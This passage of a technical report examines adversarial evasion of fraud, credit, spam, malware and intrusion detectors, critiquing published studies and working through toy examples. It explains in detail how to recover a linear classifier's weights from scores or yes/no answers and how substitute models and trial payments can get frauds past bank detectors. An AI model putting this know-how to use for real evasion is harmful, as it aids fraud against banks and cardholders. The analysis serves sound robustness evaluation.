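The balance of the test set changes which measures reveal an attack. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* evaluated its models on both a balanced test set and the original one, where it called accuracies above 97% misleading. Fok and colleagues' model flags 92% of frauds and 0.8% of genuine payments. The same rates on a test set with equal numbers of each would give the following results:

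| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The attack now clearly lowers accuracy, but precision hardly changes because there are few false alarms compared with frauds. Recall is the same on both test sets because it depends only on the frauds.

### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling before splitting the data can also inflate recall, because near-copies of test frauds end up in the training set. Hayat and Magnier call this the most common flaw in the card fraud literature.

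*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found that 34 of 71 papers proposing new methods reported resampling only the training data. Another 36 did not specify, and the results in the remaining paper implied that the whole dataset had been oversampled. According to the survey, the problem is probably larger in applied work. It cites more than 20 studies predicting preterm birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once researchers split the data before resampling.

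Class weights don't inflate scores in this way, because they create no new records. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested class weights and SMOTE on data about telecoms customers who cancel their contracts. It applied each method before the split, and only SMOTE inflated the scores. It also notes that Kabane had reproduced the SMOTE effect on card fraud data.

Artificial frauds in the test set also distort attack results. A linear classifier gives an interpolated record a score between those of the two real frauds it came from, so artificial frauds have less varied scores than real ones. In the normal example, if SMOTE paired frauds with unrelated scores, recall would be higher on artificial frauds than on real ones without an attack (0.97 compared with 0.93), but lower after an attack that lowered scores by 5.4 (0.07 compared with 0.12). The actual distortion would be smaller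 because SMOTE pairs near neighbours, whose scores tend to be similar.

Fok and colleagues describe the oversampling before the split, but their test set can't have been balanced. With as many frauds as genuine payments, a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.17 would require about 4.5 false alarms for every genuine payment. The published figures can't rule out that test frauds helped to generate artificial training frauds. Any such leakage would probably inflate the recall of their logistic regression only slightly, because a model with 30 weights and a constant has little capacity to memorise individual records.

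### Comparing results across studies

If a study tests only one attack budget, the choice of budget can determine which of two models looks more robust. Suppose two models have the same L1 norm, a threshold of 0 and a mean fraud score of 3, but the standard deviation of the scores is 2 in model A and 0.5 in model B. With a budget that lowers fraud scores by 2.4, A catches 62% of frauds and B catches 88%. With a larger budget that lowers them by 3.6, A catches 38% and B catches 12%.

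The toolbox's default budget for FGSM is 0.3. In the example that resembles Fok and colleagues' model, this budget would lower recall only from 0.93 to 0.91, so an evaluator who kept the default might conclude that the model was safe. The software can instead search in small steps for the smallest budget that changes each record's label. For a linear classifier, the flipping budget formula gives this smallest budget exactly, and the values for all detected frauds show how recall falls as the attack budget grows.

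**Attack success rate** is the share of attacked records whose label changes. Fok and colleagues attacked 93 frauds and 36 evaded the model, a success rate of 39%. Recall, which is measured over all frauds, fell by 36 percentage points. After the attack, the model missed 44% of all frauds, including those it already missed beforehand.

The attack success rate excludes frauds that the model missed before the attack, so it can make a poor detector look good. If a model catches 10 of 100 frauds and an attack hides 2 of them, the success rate is only 20%. That is lower than 39%, but this model now catches 8% of frauds, while the model with the 39% success rate still catches 56%.

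Few results can be compared directly with Fok and colleagues' test. In one of the closest, Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network on the same card data, changing each feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations. That is about 0.2 units for V1 and 0.03 for V28, whereas Fok and colleagues allowed changes of up to 2.2 units in both.

The attack changed no predicted labels, but the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) fell from 0.683 to 0.598. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs, so it depends on how the model ranks the payments. It falls when an attack moves some frauds below some genuine payments, even if every score stays on the same side of the cut-off used to assign labels.

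The fall of 0.085 that Zeng and colleagues measured is also small compared with the variation between runs. Over three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.189 before the attack and 0.262 after it. They used a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that, so each test set had about 10 frauds.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tests a linear model on peer-to-peer loans, not fraud data. Under a PGD attack, a logistic regression with ordinary training had a ROC AUC of 0.862, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive record above a random negative one. ROC AUC can't be converted into recall without the cut-off and the distribution of scores.

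## What can an attacker do without seeing the model?

A fraudster outside the bank rarely knows the classifier's weights. They can try to work out the weights from the classifier's outputs, train a substitute model and hope that records that fool it also fool the bank's classifier, or keep changing a record until it passes. The first method is especially easy against linear classifiers because they have so few unknown parameters.

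### Learning the weights from scores

A linear classifier with d features has d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant. If the model returns a probability p, the attacker can convert it back into a score with s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer then gives one linear equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b = s.

With d + 1 equations, the attacker can solve for every unknown, provided that no equation follows from the others. With fewer, infinitely many models fit the answers. Four queries are enough for the earlier three-feature model, which has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a constant of −1:

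| Record | Probability | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | the constant, −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | first weight, 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | second weight, −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | third weight, −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |

A model with the 30 features of the Kaggle card data would need 31 answers.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used queries to copy logistic regressions they had trained on public datasets. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the original on every input they tested. At the prices Google then charged for predictions, copying a model would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set.

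### Learning the weights from yes/no answers

Someone making a card payment normally learns only whether it went through. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) proved that such answers are enough to find a low-effort way to evade a linear classifier. Their attacker starts with one flagged record, one record that passes, and a measure of the effort needed to change each feature by one unit. The attacker's goal is to get a record past the classifier with the least total effort.

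The attacker's total effort is a weighted L1 norm of the feature changes, so the easiest evasion changes only one feature, the one with the largest ratio of absolute classifier weight to effort per unit of change. To find it, the attacker only needs to know the relative sizes of the classifier's weights.

An attacker who gets only yes/no answers can work out the relative sizes of the weights by measuring how far each feature must change to reach the boundary. If a record on the boundary of the three-feature model has its first feature raised by 1, it scores 2. It then returns to the boundary if the first feature falls by 1, the second rises by 2 or the third falls by 4. A feature with half the weight has to change by twice as much, so the weights have relative sizes of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The attacker can find each distance by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the boundary, and twenty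 halvings narrow the interval by a factor of about a million.

An attacker cannot learn the overall scale of the weights from the classifier's answers, but does not need it, because rescaling all the weights and the constant together affects neither the labels nor the smallest changes needed for evasion.

Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the classifier with polynomially many queries. The number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the number of digits needed to write down the model and the two starting records. By contrast, trying every combination of ten values for each of 30 features would take 10³⁰ queries.

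When Tramèr and colleagues ran Lowd and Meek's method on their logistic regressions, it needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as when the models returned probabilities. They also tried an approach that needed fewer queries. It trains a substitute model on the outputs received so far, queries the records that the substitute classifies with least confidence, and then retrains it. With 827 queries on average, the substitute matched the original model's predictions on more than 99% of tested inputs.

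Features that can only be 0 or 1 make the problem harder, because the attacker can't move them gradually towards the boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find an evasion that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes.

In tests on spam filters, the attacker could add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words. The attacker needed a median of 119,000 queries against a maximum entropy model (equivalent to logistic regression here) and 261,000 against a naive Bayes filter. In both cases, the typical evasion required less than 20% more word changes than the minimum. When the attacker could use only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 10,000 and 25,000 queries.

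### Queries through an unknown transformation

Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they idealise the attacker, who can query the classifier with any list of feature values. A fraudster can't submit a payment with V14 set to −1.26, because the model's owner computes V14 from the payment data. Tramèr and colleagues call queries that pass through the owner's processing "indirect".

If that processing is linear, the attacker doesn't need to know it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rescaling a feature is equivalent to rescaling its weight, so the attacker can treat the rescaling and the classifier as a single model of the original values. The same is true of PCA. If B is the PCA matrix and u holds the classifier's weights, the score is a linear function of the original fields with weights Bᵀu. The attacker can solve for these combined weights directly, although such answers can't be used to recover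 B and u separately.

The number of scores an attacker needs depends on how many fields they control. If a fraudster can change three fields of a payment while the rest stay fixed, the fixed fields add a constant to the score, and four scores reveal the three weights that matter. In the earlier toy model with feature weights (1, 0.8), the fields before rotation are declined payments and the new amount. Raising the amount by one standard deviation raises the score by 0.14, which is the amount's composite weight. The fraudster can learn this weight without knowing that a rotation exists, and can see that changing the amount has little effect on the score.

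A model is harder to copy when its features are processed nonlinearly. By default, Amazon's prediction service sorted each numeric feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained on the service. They inferred the bin edges by looking for values at which the output changed, then solved for the weights. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries, and the copy matched the original on every tested input. The service made this easier by accepting incomplete records and setting the missing features to zero.

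Aggregated features create a different problem, because test payments can change them. The toy model at the start of the report has a weight of 0.5 on the number of payments made on the card that day. Each test payment therefore raises the score of the next one by 0.5. A fraudster who makes a second payment at a different shop could mistake this rise for an effect of the shop. Using a new card for each test avoids the rise, but then the cardholder's history changes from test to test.

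### Searching without learning the model

An attacker can find a nearly minimal change to a record that evades the classifier without reconstructing the decision boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang, 2010) extunds Lowd and Meek's result to classifiers for which either the flagged records or the ones that pass form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. For a linear classifier, both sets are convex. The search uses polynomially many queries, and a companion paper, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), reports needing fewer queries for linear classifiers than Lowd and Meek did.

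In the three-feature model, a search can take fewer queries. The fraud that scores 3.5 has six possible single-feature changes, since each feature can go up or down. At a size of 2, only lowering the first feature gets the fraud through. The attacker can then ignore the other five changes and reduce the size of this one until it reaches the minimum, 1.75, without learning the weights of the second and third features.

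More recent attacks of this kind target tables that mix numerical and categorical columns. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents one that is also designed to satisfy realistic constraints on the columns.

### Substitute models

An attacker who has suitable data can develop attacks on a substitute model instead of querying the bank's. If the substitute has a useful gradient, the attacker can also use gradient attacks against a model that has none. A random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps as features cross the cut-offs in its trees, so *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) leaves forests out of its tests of the gradient attack CAPGD.

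Transferability is the degree to which examples made against one model also fool another. If both models are linear, it is easy to calculate. An L-infinity attack moves every feature by ε against the sign of the substitute's weight. Where the substitute has the right sign, the change lowers the real score by ε|wᵢ|. Where it has the wrong sign, the change raises the score by the same amount. So

fall in the real score = ε × (sum of |wᵢ| where the signs agree − sum of |wᵢ| where they differ).

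Suppose a substitute for the three-feature model has the wrong sign on the third weight. A budget of 1 then lowers the score by 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 instead of 3.5, and the budget needed to flip the example fraud rises from 1 to 1.4. The sizes of the substitute's weights don't affect this attack, but in L2 and L1 they determine how far each feature moves.

Two models of the same type, trained on the same table, can be poor substitutes for each other. Fok and colleagues' logistic regression and Verma and Dhar's agree on the signs of only 17 of their 30 weights. If all the weights were equal in size, an attack computed on one model would achieve (17 − 13)/30, or 13%, of the possible fall in the other's score. The attack would transfer better if the models disagreed mainly about unimportant columns.

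### Do attacks on logistic regression fool a random forest?

Fok and colleagues took the 36 altered fraud cases that their logistic regression had classified as genuine and tested them on a random forest trained on the same dataset. The forest also classified 34 of them as genuine, a reported transfer rate of 94%.

With only 36 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 82% to 98%. How Fok and colleagues selected those records matters more than how few there were. The logistic regression caught 93 frauds before the attack and still caught 57 of them afterwards. They tested only the other 36 on the forest. The share of all 93 altered frauds that would have evaded the forest could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 98%, depending on how many of the 57 untested frauds it would have caught.

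The 36 frauds were probably also the easiest cases. On a linear model, FGSM lowers every fraud's score by the same amount, so the frauds that evade detection are those that started with the lowest scores. If the forest also gave these frauds lower scores than the others, a smaller change would have been enough to make it misclassify them.

It is also unclear how many of the 36 the forest would have caught unaltered. Its printed confusion table gives a recall of 1.00, not the stated 0.95. If the table's five false alarms are really missed frauds, as the stated figures imply, and both models had the same test set, some or all of those five could be among the 34. The attack itself may then have fooled the forest as few as 29 times.

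The experiment also lacks a random-noise control. Moving every column by 2.2 in a random direction barely changes a linear model's average score, but it might easily fool a forest. A forest flags payments that fall in particular regions, and a large enough step in almost any direction can move a payment out of those regions. The attack moved the V columns by a combined distance of 11.6, more than the typical distance between two unrelated payments. If random steps of this size had fooled the forest 30 times out of 36, the logistic regression's weights would have contributed very little to the attack.

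Real transfer is still plausible. In the record that Fok and colleagues print, the attack raised V10 from −2.50 to −0.30, V12 from −3.53 to −1.33 and V14 from −3.46 to −1.26, moving all three closer to 0, the average for payments in each column. If both models had learned from the same frauds that very low values in these columns are suspicious, the same changes would help evade both. Fok and colleagues similarly suggest that the two models share decision boundaries because they share training data. A fraudster would rarely have the bank's training data, so even a well-controlled version of this test would measure what an unusually well-informed attacker could do.

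### From the laboratory to a production system

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, by a team at Sony, reports a success rate of 100% in a laboratory experiment and 13.6% in a separate experiment on a system in commercial use.

The laboratory target was an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. It was trained on about 560 of the 1,000 loan applications in a German dataset. The team adapted three attacks that use a model's outputs instead of its gradients, and ran them on risky applications that the model had correctly rejected. At first, every attack failed because the standard software stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, while the model rejected every application that scored above 0.192. After the team gave the software the right cut-off, all three attacks succeeded on every application, even when the team required valid values and held fields such as age and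 credit history fixed. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

The commercial system handled a different task, which the team kept confidential along with all details of the model. The team used a substitute model to alter fraudulent transactions and submitted 44 of them. The system gave 35 a lower risk score than the original transaction, and it accepted 6 of the 44 without human review (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 27%).

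The laboratory attacks could check each attempt against the target itself and continue until they succeeded, while the team testing the production system had only a substitute model to guide them. The models, data and cut-offs also differed. The results therefore don't show that the commercial system was seven times as robust as the laboratory model.

The 35 lower scores suggest that changes based on the substitute often went in the right direction but were too small to get most transactions accepted. The team proposes aiming for a lower score on the substitute in future, to leave more room for differences between the two models.

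### Choosing real bank transfers

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested a substitute attack that produces transfers a fraudster could actually make. They used about a million online transactions from one banking group and added artificial frauds designed with the bank's experts.

The attacker in this scenario has taken over a customer's online banking and can see a month of past transactions. The attacker proposes transfers with various amounts and times, calculates the averages and counts each would produce, and submits only those that a substitute random forest classifies as genuine. The attack requires no gradients, and every altered record corresponds to a possible transfer because its features are calculated from one.

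Carminati and colleagues compared four levels of knowledge:

- **Black-box:** the attacker has only an older dataset from the same bank.
- **Black-box with data:** the attacker has the detector's own training data.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker knows how the bank computes its features, but trains on the older data.
- **White-box:** the attacker has an exact copy of the detector.

Each attacker tried three plans, ranging from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to 5 transfers of €15,000. The ranges below cover all three. Banksealer is a system the bank itself used.

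| Detector | Recall on ordinary artificial frauds | Submitted frauds that evade (black-box) | Planned frauds that evade (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 98–100% | 97–99.5% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 60–63% | 31–39% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85–89% | 68–78% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80–87% | 57–73% |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 75–95% | 22–97% |

The logistic regression caught almost none of the evasive frauds, but it also missed 54% of the ordinary artificial frauds, so the attack raised its miss rate by about 45 percentage points. The forest's miss rate rose by nearly 60 points, from 4% to about 62%. Banksealer missed 88% of ordinary frauds, and the black-box attack evaded it no more often than that in two of the three plans. These comparisons are rough because the ordinary frauds had different amounts and patterns from the evasive ones.

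The black-box evasion rate also excludes transfers that the attacker withheld because the substitute model predicted they would be detected. In the plan with 20 small transfers, the attacker submitted 58.5% of the planned frauds and 63% of those evaded the forest, so only 37% of the planned frauds succeeded. The forest detected the attack on 93% of victims, while the logistic regression detected it on none.

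Partial knowledge helped the attacker surprisingly little. Against the random forest, evasion rates were 60–63% for a black-box attacker, 57–59% for one with the bank's training data, and 52–65% for one who knew its features. A white-box attacker submits only transfers that will pass, so the evasion rate is 100% by definition. The share of planned frauds that pass is more informative, and it was close to 100% for logistic regression.

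The older dataset came from the same bank, which probably helped the substitute. Carminati and colleagues consider such data very difficult to obtain and the attack hard to carry out in practice.

They also ran a conventional gradient attack on a neural network, editing the aggregated features directly. It fooled the network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered records fooled a random forest trained on the same data with the same features. Fok and colleagues' figure was 94%, so a single transfer rate is weak evidence about forests in general.

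The gap may arise partly because the attacks stop at different points, since records that only just cross the substitute's boundary are less likely to cross another model's. The attack on the bank data changes features step by step until it has fooled the network by a chosen margin, although Carminati and colleagues still describe the resulting changes as wide. Fok and colleagues' attack moves all 30 columns by the full budget, even if a smaller step would be enough.

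### Learning from every fraud

Query attacks assume that the attacker can query the model freely, but a card fraudster can query a bank's model only by attempting a real fraud. *FRAUD-RLA* builds its threat model around this constraint. The fraudster has a limited supply of cards, and the bank may block a card after a suspicious payment. The fraudster has no separate practice phase, so a successful attack has to find a working pattern quickly and exploit it before the bank updates its model.

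The attacker has no training data and doesn't know the model's weights. Each payment has features the attacker controls (such as the amount), features the attacker can see but not change (such as card details), and hidden features (such as the card's past payments). The altered payments don't need to look normal to people, because investigators see only the few payments that the system rates most suspicious.

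The attack uses reinforcement learning, a method that improves a strategy through rewards. For each card, the program chooses values for the controllable features. It receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it doesn't, and uses the reward to adjust its next choices.

The baseline, called Mimicry, draws the controllable features at random from a distribution fitted to genuine payments. It needs a sample of such payments, which *FRAUD-RLA* doesn't. The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each backed by a rule that rejected extreme values. These are some of the average success rates:

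| Data and features outside the attacker's control | Target | First 300 frauds | First 4,000 frauds | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, none | Forest | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Simulated payments, all aggregates hidden | Forest | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Simulated payments, all aggregates hidden | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Kaggle, half fixed and a quarter hidden | Forest | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
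| Kaggle, half fixed and a quarter hidden | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

The second and third rows are closest to ordinary card fraud, since the attacker controls only the payment itself. The attack did far better than the baseline within 300 frauds against the neural network, but gained almost nothing from 4,000 against the forest. The forest already missed 18% of unaltered frauds in that dataset, so the final success rate of 28% is a modest improvement.

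The averages include the early failures, so they understate how well the program did once it had learned. In the first row, its success rate was 0.37 over the first 1,000 frauds and 0.75 over all 4,000, so it averaged about 0.88 over the last 3,000. But a fraudster who ran out of cards after 300 attempts would have succeeded only about 45 times.

The Kaggle results are harder to interpret. Nobody outside the bank knows what V1 to V28 contain, so the experiment assigned columns to the three groups at random. It measures the effect of controlling fewer columns, but changing V14 directly isn't the same as choosing a real payment.

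*FRAUD-RLA* didn't test a linear classifier, which in principle should be easier to learn than a neural network. A given change to a feature shifts a linear classifier's score by the same amount on every card, whatever the hidden features are. The best values within fixed limits are therefore the same for every card, and the program would have to learn only one pattern. The hidden features would still determine whether that pattern was enough to get a particular payment through. If the attacker controlled too little of the total weight, many payments would fail however long the program trained.

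### Do real attackers use gradients?

There is little sign that real attackers compute gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes a collaboration between industry and academia, led by Apruzzese, that could not identify a single attacker who did and summed up its view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence of such attacks in network intrusion.

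Lists of "real-world" attacks can include demonstrations by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some of them, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who would want to do the same for gain. The Sony team's 44 transactions show what a production system would accept, but they provide no evidence that criminals have tried the method.

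Evidence on card fraud is especially limited. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that researchers have largely ignored attacks on fraud detectors. *FRAUD-RLA* cites earlier work suggesting that most fraudsters don't adapt to the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a newly stolen card, which points to simple behaviour, at least at first. But a bank that finds a missed fraud sees only the payment, not how the attacker devised it, so a careful attacker who used a substitute model might leave no trace of it.

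An attacker can also use trial and error instead of the gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real adversary might make random changes and keep the best result. This is particularly easy against a linear classifier because its score has the same gradient everywhere. If a fraudster notices that otherwise identical payments go through when the amount is smaller, they have found the sign of the amount's composite weight, which is all that FGSM would use of that weight.

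## What happens in spam, malware and intrusion detection?

Spam filters and malware detectors often use features that an attacker can change directly. A spammer can raise a filter's count of the word "meeting" by typing it, whereas a card fraudster cannot set V14 directly. These attackers face other limits, because a malicious file still has to run and a phishing email still has to persuade someone. In practice, such limits often let an attacker change a feature in only one direction.

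### Attacks that can only add

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through. The filter then adjusts to that strategy. The paper used a naive Bayes filter, which is a linear classifier because it adds up one piece of evidence per word.

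Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. Han and Rubinstein credit them with the first use of gradient descent to produce evasive inputs. Their targets included a linear support vector machine that used keyword counts from each file. Their attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the malicious code.

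If an attacker can only increase features, only those with negative weights can lower a linear classifier's score, so the positive weights drop out of the dual norm. In the earlier three-feature model, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the example fraud case has a score of 3.5. Only raising the second feature now lowers that score, so the L-infinity budget needed to flip the classification grows from 1 to 3.5. If every weight were positive, the attacker could not lower the score at all.

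When features record only whether a word is present, the attacker first adds the missing words with the most negative weights. Suppose an email scores 3.5 and the best missing words have weights of −1.2, −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6. Adding all four lowers the score to −0.1. Repeating a word has no effect in this model, but in a model that counts keywords, each copy of a negatively weighted keyword lowers the score further. Eight copies of a keyword with a weight of −0.5 would bring the same email's score below zero, unless the software caps the count.

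*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) attributes the weakness to the linear classifier's weighted sum, which lets benign features outweigh malicious ones still in the file. Adding content can also defeat other types of model. The paper cites an attack by Šrndić and Laskov on PDFRATE, a random forest, in which inserted content lowered the scores of malicious PDFs from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

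Preprocessing can make neutral words useful to a spammer. Many filters use TF-IDF, which gives a word a higher value if it is frequent in the message and a lower one if it is common across all messages. The software often then scales each message's values to an L2 length of 1. Suppose a message has one suspicious word with a value of 1 and a weight of 4, and the classifier's constant is −2. The score is 2. Adding four words with the same value and a weight of zero increases the length to √5, so scaling reduces the suspicious word's value to 0.45 and the score to −0.21.

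A spammer can also compute the changes in TF-IDF values first and then look for words that produce them. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a "magic word" attack that does this with projected gradient descent (PGD), and lists logistic regression among its targets.

### Recent results for linear classifiers

Drebin, a well-known detector of Android malware, is a linear support vector machine whose features record the presence of permissions, API calls and other strings in an app. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) attacked it with full knowledge of the model, using 100 malicious apps that had originally been detected. Every app evaded Drebin, with an average of 1.0 feature changed out of 10,000. For most of these apps, a single edit was therefore enough to move the score across the threshold. SecSVM, a version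 of Drebin with bounded weights, required 6.2 changes on average, but every app still evaded it.

An attack that edited the feature list directly needed as many changes as one that built an app. Having to build an app therefore made evasion almost no harder, whereas in the toy fraud model no payment could reproduce a successful feature attack. Each Drebin feature corresponds to something an app's author can add or, in some cases, hide. Scano and colleagues tested 50 altered apps on a real phone, and 46 behaved as before.

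Side effects can make an attack change many more features to achieve the same evasion. The earlier attack by Pierazzi and colleagues copies whole blocks of code from harmless apps, and each block brings other features with it. After Scano and colleagues repaired the attack's software, it also evaded both detectors every time, but changed an average of 20.7 features for Drebin and 26.6 for SecSVM.

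Scano and colleagues also submitted apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 commercial scanners. The average share of scanners that detected an app fell from 27% to 13%. But re-signing the apps with a new certificate, without changing their code, had already reduced it to 22%, so more than a third of the fall didn't depend on the attack's changes to the apps.

The results for phishing email are less clear. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF values from 65,804 emails. They then tested it on ordinary emails, phishing emails generated by a program, and 275 emails that an earlier research team had altered to cause errors.

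| Test emails | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Generated phishing | 85.0% | none in the set | 85.0% |
| Altered | 87.1% | 30.4% | 64.0% |

Accuracy fell by 35 percentage points on the altered emails, but this greatly overstates the benefit to a phisher. The model missed 21 of 163 phishing emails and wrongly flagged 78 of 112 legitimate ones, so almost four fifths of its errors were false alarms. These help a phisher only if the aim is to overwhelm the people who check alerts. In Fok and colleagues' fraud test, accuracy understated the benefit to the attacker because it hid a large loss of recall.

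Even the fall in recall may not come from the alterations. The model caught a slightly smaller share of the generated phishing emails than of the altered ones, though nobody had altered the generated emails to evade it. Both sets came from outside the six collections used for training, so recall may have fallen because the emails differed from the training data. Ahmed and Pourmoafi could have separated the two causes by also testing the 275 emails in their original form.

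### Which traffic features can an intruder edit?

A network detector usually classifies flows, which are summaries of the packets exchanged between two machines. An intruder controls the packets they send, but not how the victim's machine replies. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) therefore allowed attacks to change 42 of 82 features, such as the number, size and timing of the packets sent, and kept the victim's responses and the protocol fields fixed. Some of the 42 features, such as the total bytes per second, still depend partly on the victim.

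Zaro log-transformed the features and then standardised them, so a budget limits ratios instead of absolute changes. With a budget of 0.2, the value plus one can grow by a factor of about 1.9 for a typical editable feature, so a flow with 9 packets can grow to 18, and one with 999 can grow to about 1,900.

The features also depend on one another, since bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight such rules and found that, on average, between 74% and 93% of flows broke each rule after the attacks. Recomputing the dependent features after every step made little difference to the attacks' success. With a budget of 0.5, an attack that used the model's scores cut detection by a small convolutional neural network to 18.7% without recomputing and 20.7% with it. An attack that produces many invalid records therefore may not depend on them to succeed.

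Zaro tested neural networks and tree ensembles, but logarithms would make the repair especially simple for a linear classifier. For large values, the rule becomes

log(bytes per second) ≈ log(bytes) − log(duration),

which is itself linear, so an analyst can calculate composite weights as with PCA. Suppose the weights are 0.5 on log duration and 0.8 on log bytes per second. Sending the same data over twice the time raises the first feature by 0.69 and lowers the second by 0.69, so the score falls by 0.21. Editing the columns separately could lower both by 0.69 and reduce the score by 0.90, but a real flow would then have to carry only a quarter of the bytes.

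The choice of inputs may matter as much as the choice of model. Zaro's random forest detected 99.8% of attack flows under the score-based attack with a budget of 0.5. By contrast, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27% with a budget of only 0.01. They attribute the drop to the sharp cut-offs in decision trees, but Zaro's forest also has these cut-offs.

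Raj and colleagues' inputs included each flow's time and its ID, with the ID converted to an integer. Zaro removed both. If a million IDs were numbered in order, their standard deviation would be about 289,000, so a step of 0.01 standard deviations would move a flow by about 2,900 IDs. That could easily change the output of a model that had learned which ranges of IDs contained attacks. The datasets and attacks also differed, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the collapse came from these columns.

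Zaro suggests that the forest may have resisted the attack because many of its splits use features the attacker couldn't edit, but does not verify this. An analyst can make the corresponding check on a linear classifier simply by dividing the dual norm of the editable weights by that of all the weights. The ratio is the share of the worst-case fall in score that the attacker can still cause.

Resistance to altered versions of known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new kinds of attack. When Zaro left one family of attacks out of training at a time, the forest detected an average of only 76.2% of flows from the missing family. An intruder who can't disguise one attack may therefore do better by switching to a kind missing from the training data.

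### When PGD looks weaker than FGSM

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* found that PGD was a weaker attack than FGSM on standardised security data, although PGD should normally be stronger against a neural network. To test whether the step size was responsible, it ran ten-step PGD with five different step sizes against a neural network trained on UNSW-NB15, a dataset of network traffic. The last column gives the network's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

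| Attack | Step size | Furthest a feature can move before the budget applies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | full budget | full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD beat FGSM only when its ten steps were large enough to cover the largest perturbation budget. With the usual step size of 0.01, ten steps can cover at most 0.10, a third of a 0.30 budget.

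The paper explains this differently, claiming that the projection holds PGD back at small budgets and that ten steps of 0.01 cover a budget of 0.30. They cover only 0.10, so the problem arises at large budgets. It is also not specific to standardised data, since a fixed step can be too short on any scale.

On a linear classifier, the error would make the recall curve flat beyond a budget of 0.10. Up to that budget, ten steps of 0.01 from the original record give the same result as FGSM. Suppose the scores of malicious records have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the threshold is 0 and the L1 norm of the weights is 20. At a budget of 0.30, this PGD attack would leave recall at 69%, while the true worst case is 7%.

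The paper recommends setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. On a linear classifier, PGD from the original record should then match FGSM exactly if no other limits apply, so running both is a quick way to test the software before using it on a network.

### Comparison with random noise

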